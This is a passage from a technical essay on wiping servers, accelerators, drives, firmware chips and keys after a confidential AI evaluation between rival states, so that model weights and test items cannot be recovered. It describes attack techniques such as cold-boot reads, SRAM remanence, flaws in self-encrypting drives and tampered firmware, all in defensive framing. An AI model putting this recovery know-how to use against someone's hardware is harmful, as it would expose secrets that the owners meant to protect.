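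The physics is the same for a server's memory modules, but the model in the example is much larger, and Won and colleagues left larger networks to future work. An error rate of 0.04% per bit would damage about 3 billion of the example's trillion weights, and 1% would damage about 80 billion. It is hard to predict from classifiers that sort small pictures whether such a model would still work. The example's weights also have only 8 bits each. In one common 8-bit format, four of those are exponent bits, so a larger share of errors would change a weight substantially than in the 32-bit format, but the worst error would change it by a factor of 256 rather than 2^128.

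The weights owner would be unwise to take comfort from this. A state that recovered 92% of the weights intact, along with a precise description of the architecture, would have an excellent starting point for further training and far more computing power than the researchers allowed themselves. It is more reassuring that the experiment copied only the host computer's memory, not the accelerator's.

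### What is known about HBM

The confidential-computing modes protect the two kinds of DRAM in a server differently. The processors encrypt the protected program's data in working memory, so a stolen memory module should contain only ciphertext. Gu and colleagues describe HBM as unencrypted while an H100 runs. Nobody can unplug this memory, and NVIDIA's designers relied on the package to keep out ordinary probing tools.

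An attacker would therefore have to read HBM through the accelerator's own processor. Won and colleagues note that when memory is stacked inside the chip package, a cold-boot attack needs a weakness in the device's start-up sequence that lets the attacker's software run before anything overwrites the memory. NVIDIA's accelerators make this difficult because, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), they run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.) The custodian would need to find a flaw in the signature check or persuade NVIDIA to sign custom firmware. If the custodian is NVIDIA's home government, it might be able to order this in secret, and its rival has to allow for that possibility.

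A reset in confidential-computing mode also scrubs the accelerator's memory and clears its registers and on-chip SRAM before anyone else can use the device. Turning the mode on or off requires such a reset, and so does setting up a new secure session between the accelerator and the server's processor after the old one has ended. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the reset destroys the temporary keys for the encrypted traffic between the accelerator and the processor. The weights owner and the test owner encrypted their files with different keys, and copies of those could be anywhere in memory that the test program used.

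NVIDIA built this scrub for cloud companies that rent the same accelerator to one customer after another, and it suits that purpose because the next customer can only run software. The custodian of a retired test machine, however, can open it and try physical attacks that the mode was never meant to resist. Won and colleagues warn that an advanced attacker could disable a start-up wipe by tampering with the hardware. A valid attestation report also does not prove that the HBM is empty, because NVIDIA considered it impractical to measure the contents of all the memory. The scrub is best treated as a second layer on top of an overwrite that the parties do themselves.

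When eight Hopper accelerators form one protected group, data travels between them unencrypted over NVLink, the cables and switches that connect them. Blackwell encrypts this data, so the switches never handle readable weights and are less of a worry when the test ends. NVIDIA also describes encryption between the processor and the memory chips for one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, whose memory sits outside the processor package, where someone could attach a probe. If a later accelerator encrypted its HBM this way, any data left there would be unreadable as soon as the key inside the processor was gone. Two governments planning a test some years ahead could ask manufacturers for this.

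No one seems to have published a test of how long HBM keeps data without power. Since it is DRAM, seconds to minutes at room temperature is a reasonable guess. The loss should be faster at first in an accelerator that has just finished a long job, because it is hot and its heavy heat sink cools slowly. This is inferred from memory modules of a different construction, but the parties could test it at little expense. They could take the spare server that they took apart for the inventory, fill its HBM with a known pattern, cut the power for different lengths of time and see what remains. They would need the manufacturer's help to stop the firmware from wiping the memory at start-up.

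### Caches and other on-chip memory

SRAM behaves differently from DRAM, and sources disagree about how long it keeps data without power. *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale*, a 2009 paper on memory in radio-frequency tags, reports that data begins to decay after several seconds and that sufficient cold can stop the decay almost indefinitely. *Technical Perspective*, a recent commentary on attacks against SRAM, says the data is lost within milliseconds. Retention varies greatly between types of chip, which probably explains much of the difference. The disagreement doesn't matter if the hardware is left without power for an hour at room temperature.

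A bigger danger is that the SRAM never loses power. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks exploit the separate power supplies that modern chips have for different regions. An attacker can power one region from outside while the rest of the chip shuts down, and the memory in that region keeps its contents without cooling. Experimenters have also moved DRAM modules from one computer to another while an external supply kept them powered, and much of the data survived in some of the modules. A dark front panel is therefore poor evidence that every memory has lost power. The parties have to disconnect all the supplies and check for wires that should not be there.

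*Chypothermia* (2026) describes another way to attack memory, using contents that persist in a very cold chip. The attackers read the memory from outside, through physical side effects of the stored values. Signed firmware doesn't prevent this, because the attackers never run any code on the chip. The attack works only if the data is still there when the chip reaches the laboratory, which is a good reason to finish wiping before the machines leave the room.

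### Traces of values that stayed put

Overwriting replaces data held in memory as charge or as the state of a circuit. But a memory cell that holds the same value for a long time also changes physically, and the change can remain after the value is gone. Halderman and colleagues mention earlier work on this "burn-in" by the security researchers Ross Anderson and Peter Gutmann. Gutmann advised against leaving a key in one memory location for more than several minutes.

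The main cause in modern chips is bias temperature instability, a slow shift in transistors under constant voltage. In SRAM, it can affect whether a cell starts as 0 or 1 when power returns. It can also slightly slow signals in an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. *Chypothermia* cites the Pentimento attack as an example of using this aging to reconstruct data no longer in the device. In such attacks, the attacker typically loads their own firmware or circuit design after the owner has erased the data, then looks for the traces.

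In a confidential test, the values most at risk are those that stay in the same memory cells for a long time. Cache contents change constantly, so the cells have little time to age in any particular pattern. A key might remain in the same SRAM cells for weeks, and weights remain in the same part of the HBM for as long as the model is loaded. The methods that *Chypothermia* lists all concern SRAM or flip-flops, the small storage circuits inside processors and FPGAs, so they are weak evidence of any danger to weights in HBM. Keys are the more realistic worry, because an attacker can test each guess against the encrypted file.

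The parties can prevent most of this by planning before the test. The program can move the keys regularly and store them inverted half the time, so that each cell spends as long on 1 as on 0. It can also erase each key as soon as the file is decrypted, which might be within the first hour. If the model will stay loaded for weeks, the operators could reload it from time to time with the weights in different places. They could also keep FPGAs out of areas that handle readable data. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, accepts cutting the power as a way to clear volatile FPGAs for routine disposal, but a rival state with years of access is a harder case.

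### A joint procedure

Software can erase nearly all of the volatile memory in seconds, and cutting the power then clears what the software missed. The order matters because each step covers a weakness in the others. People from both states should be present throughout, and their thermometers should be running before anyone touches a power switch, because a chip that is already cold when the power goes off will retain its data for longer.

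1. **Overwrite.** The operators stop the test program and fill the HBM and the working memory with new data. An H100 can write roughly 3 TB a second to its HBM, so its 80 GB take well under a second. The wiping program cannot overwrite the memory it is running in, so it should run a second time from another location. One pass is enough for the charge in a cell, as the chip drives each capacitor to its new level. If both sides contribute the random data, they can also use it later to check the result.
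2. **Reset.** They reset the accelerators in confidential-computing mode, which scrubs the HBM again and clears registers and on-chip memory that the wiping program may not have been able to reach.
3. **Shut down.** They shut the servers down in an orderly way, so that no drive controller mistakes the event for a power failure and saves its cache to flash.
4. **Cut all power.** They unplug every power supply and remove every battery, including the small one for the settings memory and any that protect a drive cache. The management controller runs whenever the server is plugged in, even with the server switched off. Data cables should come out too, since some of them carry power.
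5. **Discharge.** With everything unplugged, they hold down each server's power button to drain the capacitors on the circuit boards.
6. **Wait.** The servers stay in view of both sides at room temperature for an agreed time, while both sides log the temperature.

Steps 1 and 2 protect against somebody who reaches the memory quickly. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe against RAM attacks* (2025), about a tool that overwrites a computer's memory, distinguishes cold-boot attacks from warm-boot attacks, in which the attacker reads leftover data with their own software. An overwrite works against both if it covers every address. Steps 4 to 6 work even if the overwrite missed something or one side has secretly altered the program to skip a region.

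The best official reference for how long to wait is the NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (19 February 2026), which applies to equipment that has held information up to top secret. It accepts removing all power, including backup batteries, for at least one hour as a way to sanitize DRAM, SRAM and volatile FPGAs. The advice about the power button also comes from this manual. It explicitly rules out power removal for newer kinds of RAM that keep their contents without power, such as magnetic RAM.

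One hour is 30 times as long as 3mdeb's slowest module needed and about 100 times as long as the slowest machine needed in 2008. The manual gives no temperature, and it covers routine disposal by the NSA and its contractors, where nobody has a motive to chill the chips, hide a battery or keep a power supply connected. In a test between rivals, someone present may have a motive to do all three.

By the rough rule given earlier, if the worst module needs two minutes at 20 °C, an hour is just long enough at about −29 °C. Won and colleagues recovered nearly all the data from a chip at −30 °C, so a successful chill could leave no safety margin. Waiting a full day would cover temperatures down to about −75 °C by the same rule, and would be a very small burden for two governments compared with the rest of the test. They could also warm the room to 40 °C, which should make the data disappear about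 four times as fast. No realistic wait would be long enough at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so both sides still have to make sure that nobody brings any in.

The temperature log needs more than the built-in sensors, because a sensor on a memory module does not measure the temperature inside the memory chips, and the sensors within an accelerator stop working when the power is off. Each side could attach its own thermometers to the heat sinks and point a thermal camera at the open servers. In liquid-cooled machines, whoever controls the coolant can cool the chips without going near them, so the operators should turn off the pumps at step 4 and log the coolant's temperature until then.

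If the power fails before step 1, the HBM still holds weights, nobody can overwrite it, and a drive controller may be copying its cache to flash. Both sides should then stay, disconnect the servers so that they do not restart by themselves, and begin the wait at once. After the wait, they can restart the machines under supervision and carry out the whole procedure from the beginning.

Orosa, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CODIC*, propose memory chips that would make such accidents less worrying. Whenever a chip received power, it would overwrite all its cells before anyone could read them, even if a thief had moved it to another machine. Their method took half as long as the best earlier one in their evaluation. They prefer it to leaving the memory without refresh for a while, because that does not work if someone keeps the chip cold. The method would need small changes to the memory chips,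 so today's servers cannot use it, and the people in the room will have to wait for the memory to lose its contents.

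## Erasing drives, firmware chips and keys

Waiting empties the working memory, but the drives and firmware chips keep everything they held when the test stopped. If the parties ran the servers without drives, the storage machine that fed them holds the encrypted weights, the encrypted test items and any readable data left by logs or crashes. Every circuit board also has small chips that could hold a key. Nearly all of this memory is flash, and most of it is managed by a controller, a small processor in the drive that moves data without signalling the computer.

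### Why overwriting misses data

A flash cell stores data as electric charge trapped in a transistor, where it can stay for years. The chip writes data in pages of several kilobytes, but it can erase only whole blocks of hundreds of pages or more. When a computer overwrites a file, the controller therefore writes the new version to an empty page, updates its map of where data is stored, and marks the old page as out of date. Until the controller erases the block containing the old page, anyone who reads the chips directly can recover the old version.

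Blocks also wear out, often after a few thousand erasures, so the controller spreads writes evenly across them (wear leveling), which scatters old copies of data around the drive. Wear leveling requires spare capacity. The controller also retires blocks that start to fail, and these may still hold data.

The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard, which NIST withdrew when it published the final guidelines that September, describes a drive with 1,024 GB of flash and 900 GB of usable addresses. Filling every address once writes 900 GB, so up to 124 GB, or 12% of the flash, can keep its old contents. If each pass missed a random 12%, about 242 of the 2,000 test items would survive one pass, 29 would survive two, and three or four would survive three. A controller that used its blocks in strict rotation would do better, because the second pass would begin with the 124 GB that the first one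 missed, but extra passes still wouldn't overwrite retired blocks.

The draft advises against overwriting a magnetic disk many times, because a second pass usually lands on the same spot as the first and adds little. This advice suits flash less well, since a second pass there can reach data the first one missed. A rival state needs stronger assurance than overwriting gives, and for that the draft recommends purging or destroying the drive. Even KillDisk, which sells overwriting software, concedes that overwriting from the computer does not meet the purge standard on flash drives.

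### What experimenters found on erased drives

In the classic experiment, reported in *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues filled drives with recognizable patterns, erased them in various ways, took them apart and read the flash chips directly with a device that cost about $1,000 to build. Overwriting single files failed every time, leaving between 4% and 75% of the contents on the internal drives. Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough, but after 20 passes one drive still held about 1% of the data, or 1 GB, which is 125 times the size of the test items.

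The drives' built-in erase commands gave mixed results. Eight of the 12 drives reported support for the standard command. Of those eight, four erased everything. Two had a bug that often stopped the command from working, though they correctly reported the failure. One reported success but left all its data in place. The eighth encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not tell whether the command had worked.

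Those drives are more than 15 years old, and manufacturers have had time to fix such bugs. Apparently no equally broad public test covers current data-center drives, so nobody outside the manufacturers can give a failure rate for them. For two governments that distrust each other, the drive that falsely reported success is the most worrying case, because an honest mistake and deliberate sabotage would have looked the same.

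Careless handling can also leave data behind. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider et al., 2021) reports recovering a previous user's data from 75 of 614 cheap USB drives sold as new, because those 75 contained recycled chips. The two states should therefore start with drives whose origin they know, and inspect a sample.

Other experiments show that flash memory can retain traces of deleted data. Skorobogatov (2005), in *Data Remanence in Flash Memory Devices*, showed that erased cells in some microcontrollers did not fully return to their original state, so a laboratory could tell which cells had held data. Hasan and Ray (2020), in *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage*, tested scrubbing, which deletes a single page by charging all its cells instead of erasing the whole block. They recovered some or all of the data from a commercial chip, because cells that had been charged for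 a long time differed slightly from newly charged ones.

Neither result shows that anyone can read a modern drive after a full block erase. Skorobogatov worked with old chips, whose cells are much larger than those in a current drive, and Hasan and Ray attacked a different technique. But the custodian in a confidential test would have years to try, and would need to recover only 8 MB, or a single key. Filling the drive with random data before erasing it is a sensible precaution, because the cells' last values would then be worthless.

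### Block erase

SNIA (2024), the storage industry's trade association, lists overwriting, block erase and cryptographic erase as the standard techniques. In a block erase, the computer sends the drive one command, and the drive's controller applies a high voltage to each block in turn to pull out the trapped charge. The controller can reach the spare capacity and, if its firmware is written to do so, the retired blocks. Block erase is therefore far more thorough than any erasure done by a program on the computer.

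The drawback is that the drive's firmware both carries out the command and reports whether it worked. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge in their draft that using such commands means trusting the vendor, and that users may be unable to find out how a particular drive carries them out. They suggest asking the vendor which areas the command does not cover, how long it should take and what tests the vendor has run. The two states should also ask what the drive does when a retired block fails to erase, because a drive that skips the block could still truthfully report that it had erased every block in service.

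Before the test, the states could check whether erasure works by buying several drives from the same batch, filling and erasing them, then desoldering the chips and reading them, as Wei and colleagues did. If a fault occurs at random in one drive in 20, testing 10 drives gives only a 40% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes about 59 drives. A design flaw that affects the whole model is much easier to find, since a single drive should show it. Sampling can't detect a later change to the firmware on the drive used in the test.

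### Cryptographic erase

A drive that encrypts everything it stores can be wiped faster, by cryptographic erase. NIST's glossary entry *CE*, citing the final guidelines of September 2025, defines this as purging a drive by sanitizing at least one of the keys that protect its data, "making recovery of the decrypted target data infeasible." The ciphertext stays on the drive, but destroying the 32-byte key makes a terabyte of weights unreadable. According to the draft, this typically takes a fraction of a second.

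The controller in a self-encrypting drive creates a media encryption key and encrypts all incoming data with it. A second key, often derived from a password, usually encrypts, or "wraps", the first. The withdrawn draft's definition named only these two kinds of key, but Chandramouli and Hibbard's final version allows more kinds and explains when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable. The change is useful here because each owner encrypts its file at home with a key that the drive did not generate.

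The draft attaches conditions to the method, and BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, describes similar ones in the final text. A confidential test could break any of them:

| Condition | How the test could break it |
|---|---|
| The drive encrypted the data before storing it | Operators turn on encryption after an error log has already recorded some questions |
| Encryption covers every area that can hold the secret | The drive leaves its own logs or a start-up area unencrypted |
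| The erasure removes every copy of the key | An old copy survives in a retired block or in a server's firmware chip |
| Nobody has a backup or escrowed key (a copy left with someone for safekeeping) | A state, a contractor or the manufacturer kept one |
| The key and the cipher are both strong | The drive generated its key from predictable numbers |

The condition on key copies is the hardest for rivals to prove to each other, because nobody can show that a 32-byte number does not exist somewhere else. This is less of a problem for the owners' own files. If the weights owner keeps a copy of its key at home, it risks only its own secret and can delete the copy whenever it likes, though the copy that the test program used is still a concern. Data left on the drive in readable form is at greater risk, because the drive's key is often its only protection and whoever supplied the drive might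 already know that key.

The draft's sample vendor statement describes an imaginary Acme drive that may find a defect where it stores the key. The drive then tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if everything else went well. The old key could therefore remain in a damaged cell after the drive has reported a successful erasure. The drive also keeps its log after the erasure. A government that reads only "supports cryptographic erase" on the label would not learn either of these facts.

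The strength of the method, in the draft's formula, is the lesser of two strengths:

strength = min(strength of the key, strength of the cipher and the way the drive uses it).

According to BitRaser, the final guidelines require at least 128 bits. A 256-bit key can be much weaker than its length suggests. If a faulty generator can produce only about a trillion different keys, they have a strength of 40 bits, and a computer that tries a billion a second can test them all in 18 minutes. Wrapping can cause the same problem. If the drive destroys only the wrapping key and leaves the wrapped media key in place, an attacker can try to break the wrapping. Wrapping that relies on an eight-digit PIN gives about 27 bits of strength if nothing else protects it.

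Most self-encrypting drives use a form of the standard cipher AES called XTS-AES. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026), a set of slides for a SNIA webinar, reports that earlier versions of the XTS-AES standard put practically no limit on how much data a drive could encrypt with one key. The 2025 revision recommends at most 1 tebibyte (TiB, about 1.1 TB) per key and forbids more than 256 TiB. The model in the example just fits within the recommended limit, but a full 1.92 TB drive exceeds it. An existing drive of that size is still far below the maximum and no cause for alarm, but two governments buying new equipment could easily ask for more than one key per drive.

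### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

Real drives have failed to protect data for reasons unrelated to the strength of their keys. Meijer and van Gastel (2019), in *Self-Encrypting Deception*, analyzed the firmware of drives that three manufacturers had made between 2014 and 2018. On many models they could recover all the data without knowing the password. In some of them the encryption key did not depend on the password. The firmware only checked the password before using a key that was available anyway, so the researchers changed the check to accept any password.

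Most of these flaws expose data on a locked drive, where the key still exists. If the drive had really destroyed the key, the password trick would have produced only ciphertext, so the study does not show that cryptographic erase fails on those models. It does show that well-known companies sold drives with basic encryption mistakes for years, and that customers could not see those mistakes from outside.

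A flaw in Samsung's 840 EVO applies directly to erasing. The drive could store its key in flash subject to wear leveling. When the owner set a password, the drive wrote a protected version of the key, but the old unprotected version could remain in another block. A drive that replaces its key during a cryptographic erase could leave the old one behind in the same way. The problem of overwriting flash would then remain, but for a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of data.

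The two states can avoid depending on the drive alone by having the storage machine encrypt everything, including logs and temporary files, before it reaches the drive. Each state supplies a random 256-bit number, and the machine combines them into one key, which it keeps only in working memory. Neither state can work out the key from its own number, and cutting the power destroys the key. According to the draft, encryption software often saves its keys on the same drive as the data, so the states would have to check that this program never does.

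Hardware makers are developing similar methods. SNIA describes Key Per I/O, in which each write command can use a different key. The keys stay in a separate appliance, and the drive loses them when its power is cut. Chandramouli and colleagues list a specification for multiparty authorization, which uses external keys to control access to a drive and to sanitize it. They also list L.O.C.K., which identifies a way to erase keys using fuses. A blown fuse cannot be reset, so wear leveling cannot leave an old copy of the key elsewhere. For a confidential test, the most useful product would be a drive that needs a key from each state, so that either state could disable it by destroying its own key.

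### When a rival keeps the ciphertext for decades

Cryptographic erase differs from the other methods because it leaves the custodian with all the data in encrypted form. The custodian can store the drive for 30 years and wait for a better attack on the cipher. It may not need the drive if its monitoring equipment recorded the encrypted upload.

Trying every 256-bit key will not work. If a state built a trillion machines that each tested 10^18 keys a second, in a century they would get through about 3 × 10^39 keys. That is more than all the 128-bit keys but a tiny share of the 10^77 possible 256-bit keys. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. For a 256-bit key that is still 2^128 steps, nearly all of them done one after another.

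Connolly reports in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* that the final guidelines caution that future computers, including quantum ones, could make cryptographic erase inadequate for data that stays sensitive for a long time. Connolly works for Blancco, which sells erasure products, but the caution is reasonable. A large quantum computer would be a much greater danger to the older public-key methods that computers use to exchange keys over a network. If the weights owner sent its file key to the site that way, a rival who had recorded the exchange could attack it instead of the file's cipher.

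A mathematical discovery could do similar damage without a quantum computer. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that each, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Those standards cover key exchange and digital signatures, not the cipher that encrypts a drive's data. Without the names of the algorithms, outsiders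 cannot tell whether the discovery affects the encryption on a particular drive.

The news does make it harder to sign an agreement that relies on a cipher lasting until 2050. A state can replace a weak cipher on its own computers, but it can't re-encrypt a drive in its rival's vault. This matters more for test questions about weapons than for the weights, which will probably be obsolete by then.

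Some precautions take little effort. The owners can carry their keys to the site by hand, so there is no key exchange to record. They can bring the encrypted files on a drive that stays in the room, so the rival never gets a legitimate copy of the ciphertext. Each owner can also encrypt its file twice, with unrelated ciphers and independent keys, so that an attacker would generally have to break both. After the test, the parties should erase the blocks as well as the key. Anyone who later broke the encryption would then have nothing to decrypt, unless the block erase had also failed.

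### Zeroizing the keys

The remaining task is to destroy the keys themselves. Security engineers call this zeroization, though the new values need not be zeros. The international standard is ISO/IEC 19790, and the US standard FIPS 140-3 adopts its requirements for cryptographic modules, the chips or programs that store and use keys. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft refers to the ISO standard for key sanitization and gives overwriting with all zeros, all ones or random data as examples.

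The standard has four security levels. At level 1, the operator may carry out part of the erasure by following a written procedure. At levels 2 and 3, the module must erase its unprotected keys itself and signal when it has finished, and it may not do this by overwriting them with other unprotected keys. At level 4, the erasure must be immediate and impossible to interrupt, and it must cover protected keys too. Two rival states would probably want level 4 wherever they can buy it, because a custodian might otherwise cut the power before the erasure finishes.

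A FIPS certificate applies to the particular module and firmware version that a laboratory tested. It doesn't show that the chip in the room is genuine or that nobody has copied its key. The American and Canadian governments run the validation program, so a rival of the United States may find a certificate unconvincing. ISO/IEC 19790 is an international standard, so each side could have its own laboratory test samples against it.

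The parties should zeroize keys in an order that never destroys a key someone still needs. They first confirm that the agreed record is readable, then destroy the owners' file keys, the shared storage key and the drives' media keys, and finally any keys in the servers' security chips. Keys in working memory require the memory procedure instead. Each machine must stay powered on until its keys are gone, because a module without power cannot zeroize them.

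The two states cannot overwrite the accelerators' identity keys, because the manufacturer sets them permanently with fuses. The states can instead record the 32 serial numbers and ask the manufacturer to revoke the matching certificates, so that people no longer accept reports signed with those keys. An accelerator without a valid certificate can still do ordinary computing, but it would not suit a buyer who needs confidential computing.

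### Rewriting firmware chips

Firmware chips are easier to erase than drives in one respect. The chip that holds a server's start-up code is usually simple flash memory with no controller, wear leveling or hidden spare capacity, so a technician who writes to every address reaches every ordinary memory cell.

The rewriting should not go through the server, because the firmware that is already there would carry out the update. Tampered firmware could skip a region, save a key and still report success. It is safer to leave the machine unplugged and connect a programmer, a small device that reads and writes memory chips, directly to the chip. The procedure would be:

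1. Before the test, both states agree on a complete image for each chip, record its hash, and keep separate copies. The image fills unused space with fixed random data, so that no part of the chip is free for other use.
2. After the test, a technician reads the chip and checks its contents against the hash saved that morning. Any unexplained change goes into the record before anyone erases it.
3. The programmer fills the chip with random data, erases it and writes the agreed image.
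4. Each side reads the whole chip with its own programmer and compares it with the image.

The two sides should expect some differences between boards, because each board has its own serial number, network addresses and settings. They need to record these values in advance and include them in the image for that board. An unexplained field labeled "calibration data" may be harmless, but if it is 32 bytes long, it could hold a 256-bit key.

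Some chips also have a few hundred bytes of one-time memory, which the owner can write and then lock forever. An ordinary erase command does not erase it. A technician can read this memory and compare it with its contents from before the test, but the only way to get rid of a key written there is to replace the chip.

The larger firmware memories behave more like drives. The 8 GB flash of a management controller usually has its own small controller, with wear leveling and spare blocks, so rewriting every address could leave old data behind. If the flash is soldered to the motherboard rather than on a removable card, the parties can ask the manufacturer for an erase command that covers the spare blocks, or pay someone to remove the chip.

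The two states may be unable to rewrite the accelerator's own firmware chip without help. NVIDIA's accelerators accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so the states can't write their own image, but they can ask for an official one and compare the chip's full contents with it. A new chip would usually cost a few dollars, so replacing the old one makes sense wherever a technician can do it safely. Either state could supply the replacement, as long as the other picked it at random from a batch.

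### Whether erased hardware may be reused

The two main official American sources differ on whether a drive can be reused after erasure. NIST's guidelines allow reuse of a properly purged drive. The NSA manual of February 2026 gives two methods for flash and other non-volatile solid-state memory, disintegration in an approved machine or incineration above 500 °C, and adds that NSA's lists of evaluated products may specify others. It does not list block erase or cryptographic erase, and it defines sanitization as a process that leaves the device "inoperable".

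(The manual does not follow its own definition in every case. It lets people sanitize DRAM by cutting the power, and the DRAM still works afterwards.)

NIST has good reasons to allow reuse. Its guidelines are for organizations with all kinds of data, and no foreign laboratory will ever try to recover most of it. In the draft, NIST mentions the cost of equipment and the environmental damage from destroying it, and tells organizations to weigh these against the harm from a leak. Chandramouli and colleagues say many organizations find destruction less and less acceptable. In its commentary on the engineering standard for erasing storage, SNIA likewise reserves destruction for drives on which the other methods, or the checks on them, have failed.

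The NSA's caution makes sense for an agency that handles top-secret material. Its manual calls for protection against recovery by "any known technique or analysis". If the agency destroys its drives, it doesn't have to examine the firmware of every model or trust every manufacturer, and replacing a drive is a small expense compared with the harm from a top-secret leak. The manual doesn't give this reasoning, but the experiments on faulty erase commands support it.

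The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Connolly quotes the final NIST text as advising that "the purge sanitization method should be used instead of the clear sanitization method" when possible, but also reports that NIST advises destroying highly sensitive media that leave the organization. NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only with special approval, and they refer readers to NSA specifications as one acceptable source of technical rules. An American official who followed NIST's advice exactly would therefore probably also destroy the drives from a confidential test, since at least one state loses control of hardware that held its secrets.

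Reuse would make more sense in a permanent test center where the drives never leave the building. Both states would control the drives between tests, which is closer to what NIST means by internal reuse. A failed erasure would still matter because a rival's software might get access to the same drive in the next test, but the rival could not take the chips to a laboratory. The parties might purge the drives after each test and destroy them when they are retired.

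Specialists have not settled what a purge has to achieve. Chandramouli and colleagues, two of whom wrote the NIST guidelines, list several open questions, including whether a purge should still have to resist advanced laboratory techniques and what counts as "proof" of sanitization. A treaty that only requires a "purge to the NIST standard" could therefore leave two governments arguing over what they had agreed to. A better treaty would name the drive model, the firmware version, the exact commands and the steps to take if a command fails.

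The parties don't need to settle this argument for the drives in the example. Each drive costs very little compared with the value of the secrets on it, so they can erase the keys, erase the blocks and then destroy the drives anyway. The accelerators are more difficult. Under the NSA's manual, 80 GB of HBM counts as wiped after an hour without power, but the 1 MB firmware chip on the same card does not. A technician can remove that chip and have it burned, but nobody can remove the fuses inside the processor, which also keep their contents without power. The manual does not mention fuses. If the two states decide that fuses count as storage, a strict reading would require them to destroy all 32 accelerators.

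## Convincing a rival that the memory is empty

Each step in the wiping ends with a sign of success, such as a message on a screen or a light on a drive. Before a state loses sight of the hardware, it has to decide how far to trust those signs, because its rival may have built, supplied or operated the machines.

In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which means checking that the erasing operation finished properly, from validation, which means deciding whether the data is gone. Blancco reports that the final guidelines keep the distinction and expect organizations to do both. Suppose someone puts a solid-state drive through a degausser, a machine that erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field. If the degausser works as designed, the operation passes verification. But it should fail validation, because flash memory is not magnetic and the data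 is probably still there.

For most organizations, validating an erasure is largely a review of records. Under the draft, staff check that the erasing tool reported completion, look for errors and consider whether the method suited the device. They don't have to read back samples of the contents unless their organization requires it. In the final version, Chandramouli and Hibbard also address how to establish trust in a vendor's erase commands. This guidance assumes one organization that can choose its vendors and discipline its staff. In a confidential test, each state has to do its own validation, and the completion report may come from a drive that its rival supplied.

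### Why a success message persuades nobody

The obvious check, reading the memory back to see whether it is full of zeros, does not prove that anything was erased. A rigged drive's controller could return zeros for every request and leave the flash chips untouched. The rule "always return zero" takes up almost no space, so the drive would have plenty of room for the old data.

Attestation seems more promising because the device signs its report. Gu and colleagues describe what an H100's report contains: 64 records, each with a hash of some component such as a piece of firmware or a security setting. Checking it involves three steps:

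1. The checking software follows a chain of five certificates from the accelerator's own key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
2. It uses the accelerator's certificate to check the signature on the report.
3. It downloads the correct hashes from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the reported ones.

A state that suspects NVIDIA, or suspects the US government of pressuring it, gains little from this, because NVIDIA made the chip, issued the certificates and published the correct answers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* rejects such schemes for that reason. It says rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

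Even an accurate report doesn't cover the contents of the HBM, so at best it shows that the accelerator runs firmware that is supposed to scrub memory on reset. Gu and colleagues also found a gap in how the accelerator reports on scrubbing. When the driver frees memory, it sends signed commands to a small security processor, which overwrites that memory. The security processor cannot encrypt anything, so its "finished" signal travels back through memory that the host can alter. The researchers did not demonstrate an attack, but a host that forged this signal could presumably make the driver treat an unfinished scrub as complete.

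### Proofs of secure erasure

A better check would work even if none of the device, its firmware and its maker could be trusted. Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed such a check, which they called a proof of secure erasure, for small embedded devices, such as sensors, that might contain malware. The device has to prove that its memory is full of new data. Because the memory has a fixed capacity, this leaves no room for the old data.

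The party that wants the proof is the verifier, and the device being erased is the prover. In its simplest form the protocol works like this:

1. Both sides agree on how much memory the device has. Call it *n* bits.
2. They cut the device off from everything except the verifier.
3. The verifier sends *n* random bits. The device has to store all of them, which overwrites whatever was there.
4. Only after the last bit has arrived does the device send the whole stream back.
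5. The verifier compares the returned stream with the one it sent.

The data has to be random because random data cannot be compressed. A device could store a billion zeros as a short description, but it would have to store every result of a billion coin flips. The wait in step 4 is also essential, because a device that could return each bit as it arrived would never need to store more than one.

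Suppose the device secretly keeps *s* bits of old data. It then has *n* − *s* bits left for the stream, which can be in 2^(*n* − *s*) different states. Each state leads to one answer, so the device can answer correctly for at most 2^(*n* − *s*) streams. The verifier picked its stream from 2^*n* possibilities, so the device succeeds with a probability of at most

2^(*n* − *s*) / 2^*n* = 2^(−*s*).

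With a 4-bit memory, for example, there are 16 possible streams. A device that keeps one old bit has three bits left, or eight states, so it can pass for at most half of the streams. Keeping 10 bits gives it about one chance in a thousand. Keeping a 256-bit key gives it one chance in about 10^77, so a passed proof rules out that the device kept even the smallest secret in the test. Mixing the old data with the new doesn't help, because the device would still need to hold *n* + *s* bits of information in *n* bits of memory.

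Perito and Tsudik shortened the device's reply to a few dozen bytes. In their protocol, the device returns a keyed hash of the stream, and the key is the last part of the stream. The device can't begin the calculation until the whole stream has arrived, so it still has to store all of it.

In a test between states, a short answer also limits how much a rigged machine can leak. In the simple version, the machine returns the full random stream, so a rigged one could deliberately fail and send the model's weights instead. The verifier would notice the mismatch, but it would also have the weights. If the parties want the full stream back, the computer that receives it should stay in the room, be listed in the inventory and show the people outside only "pass" or "fail".

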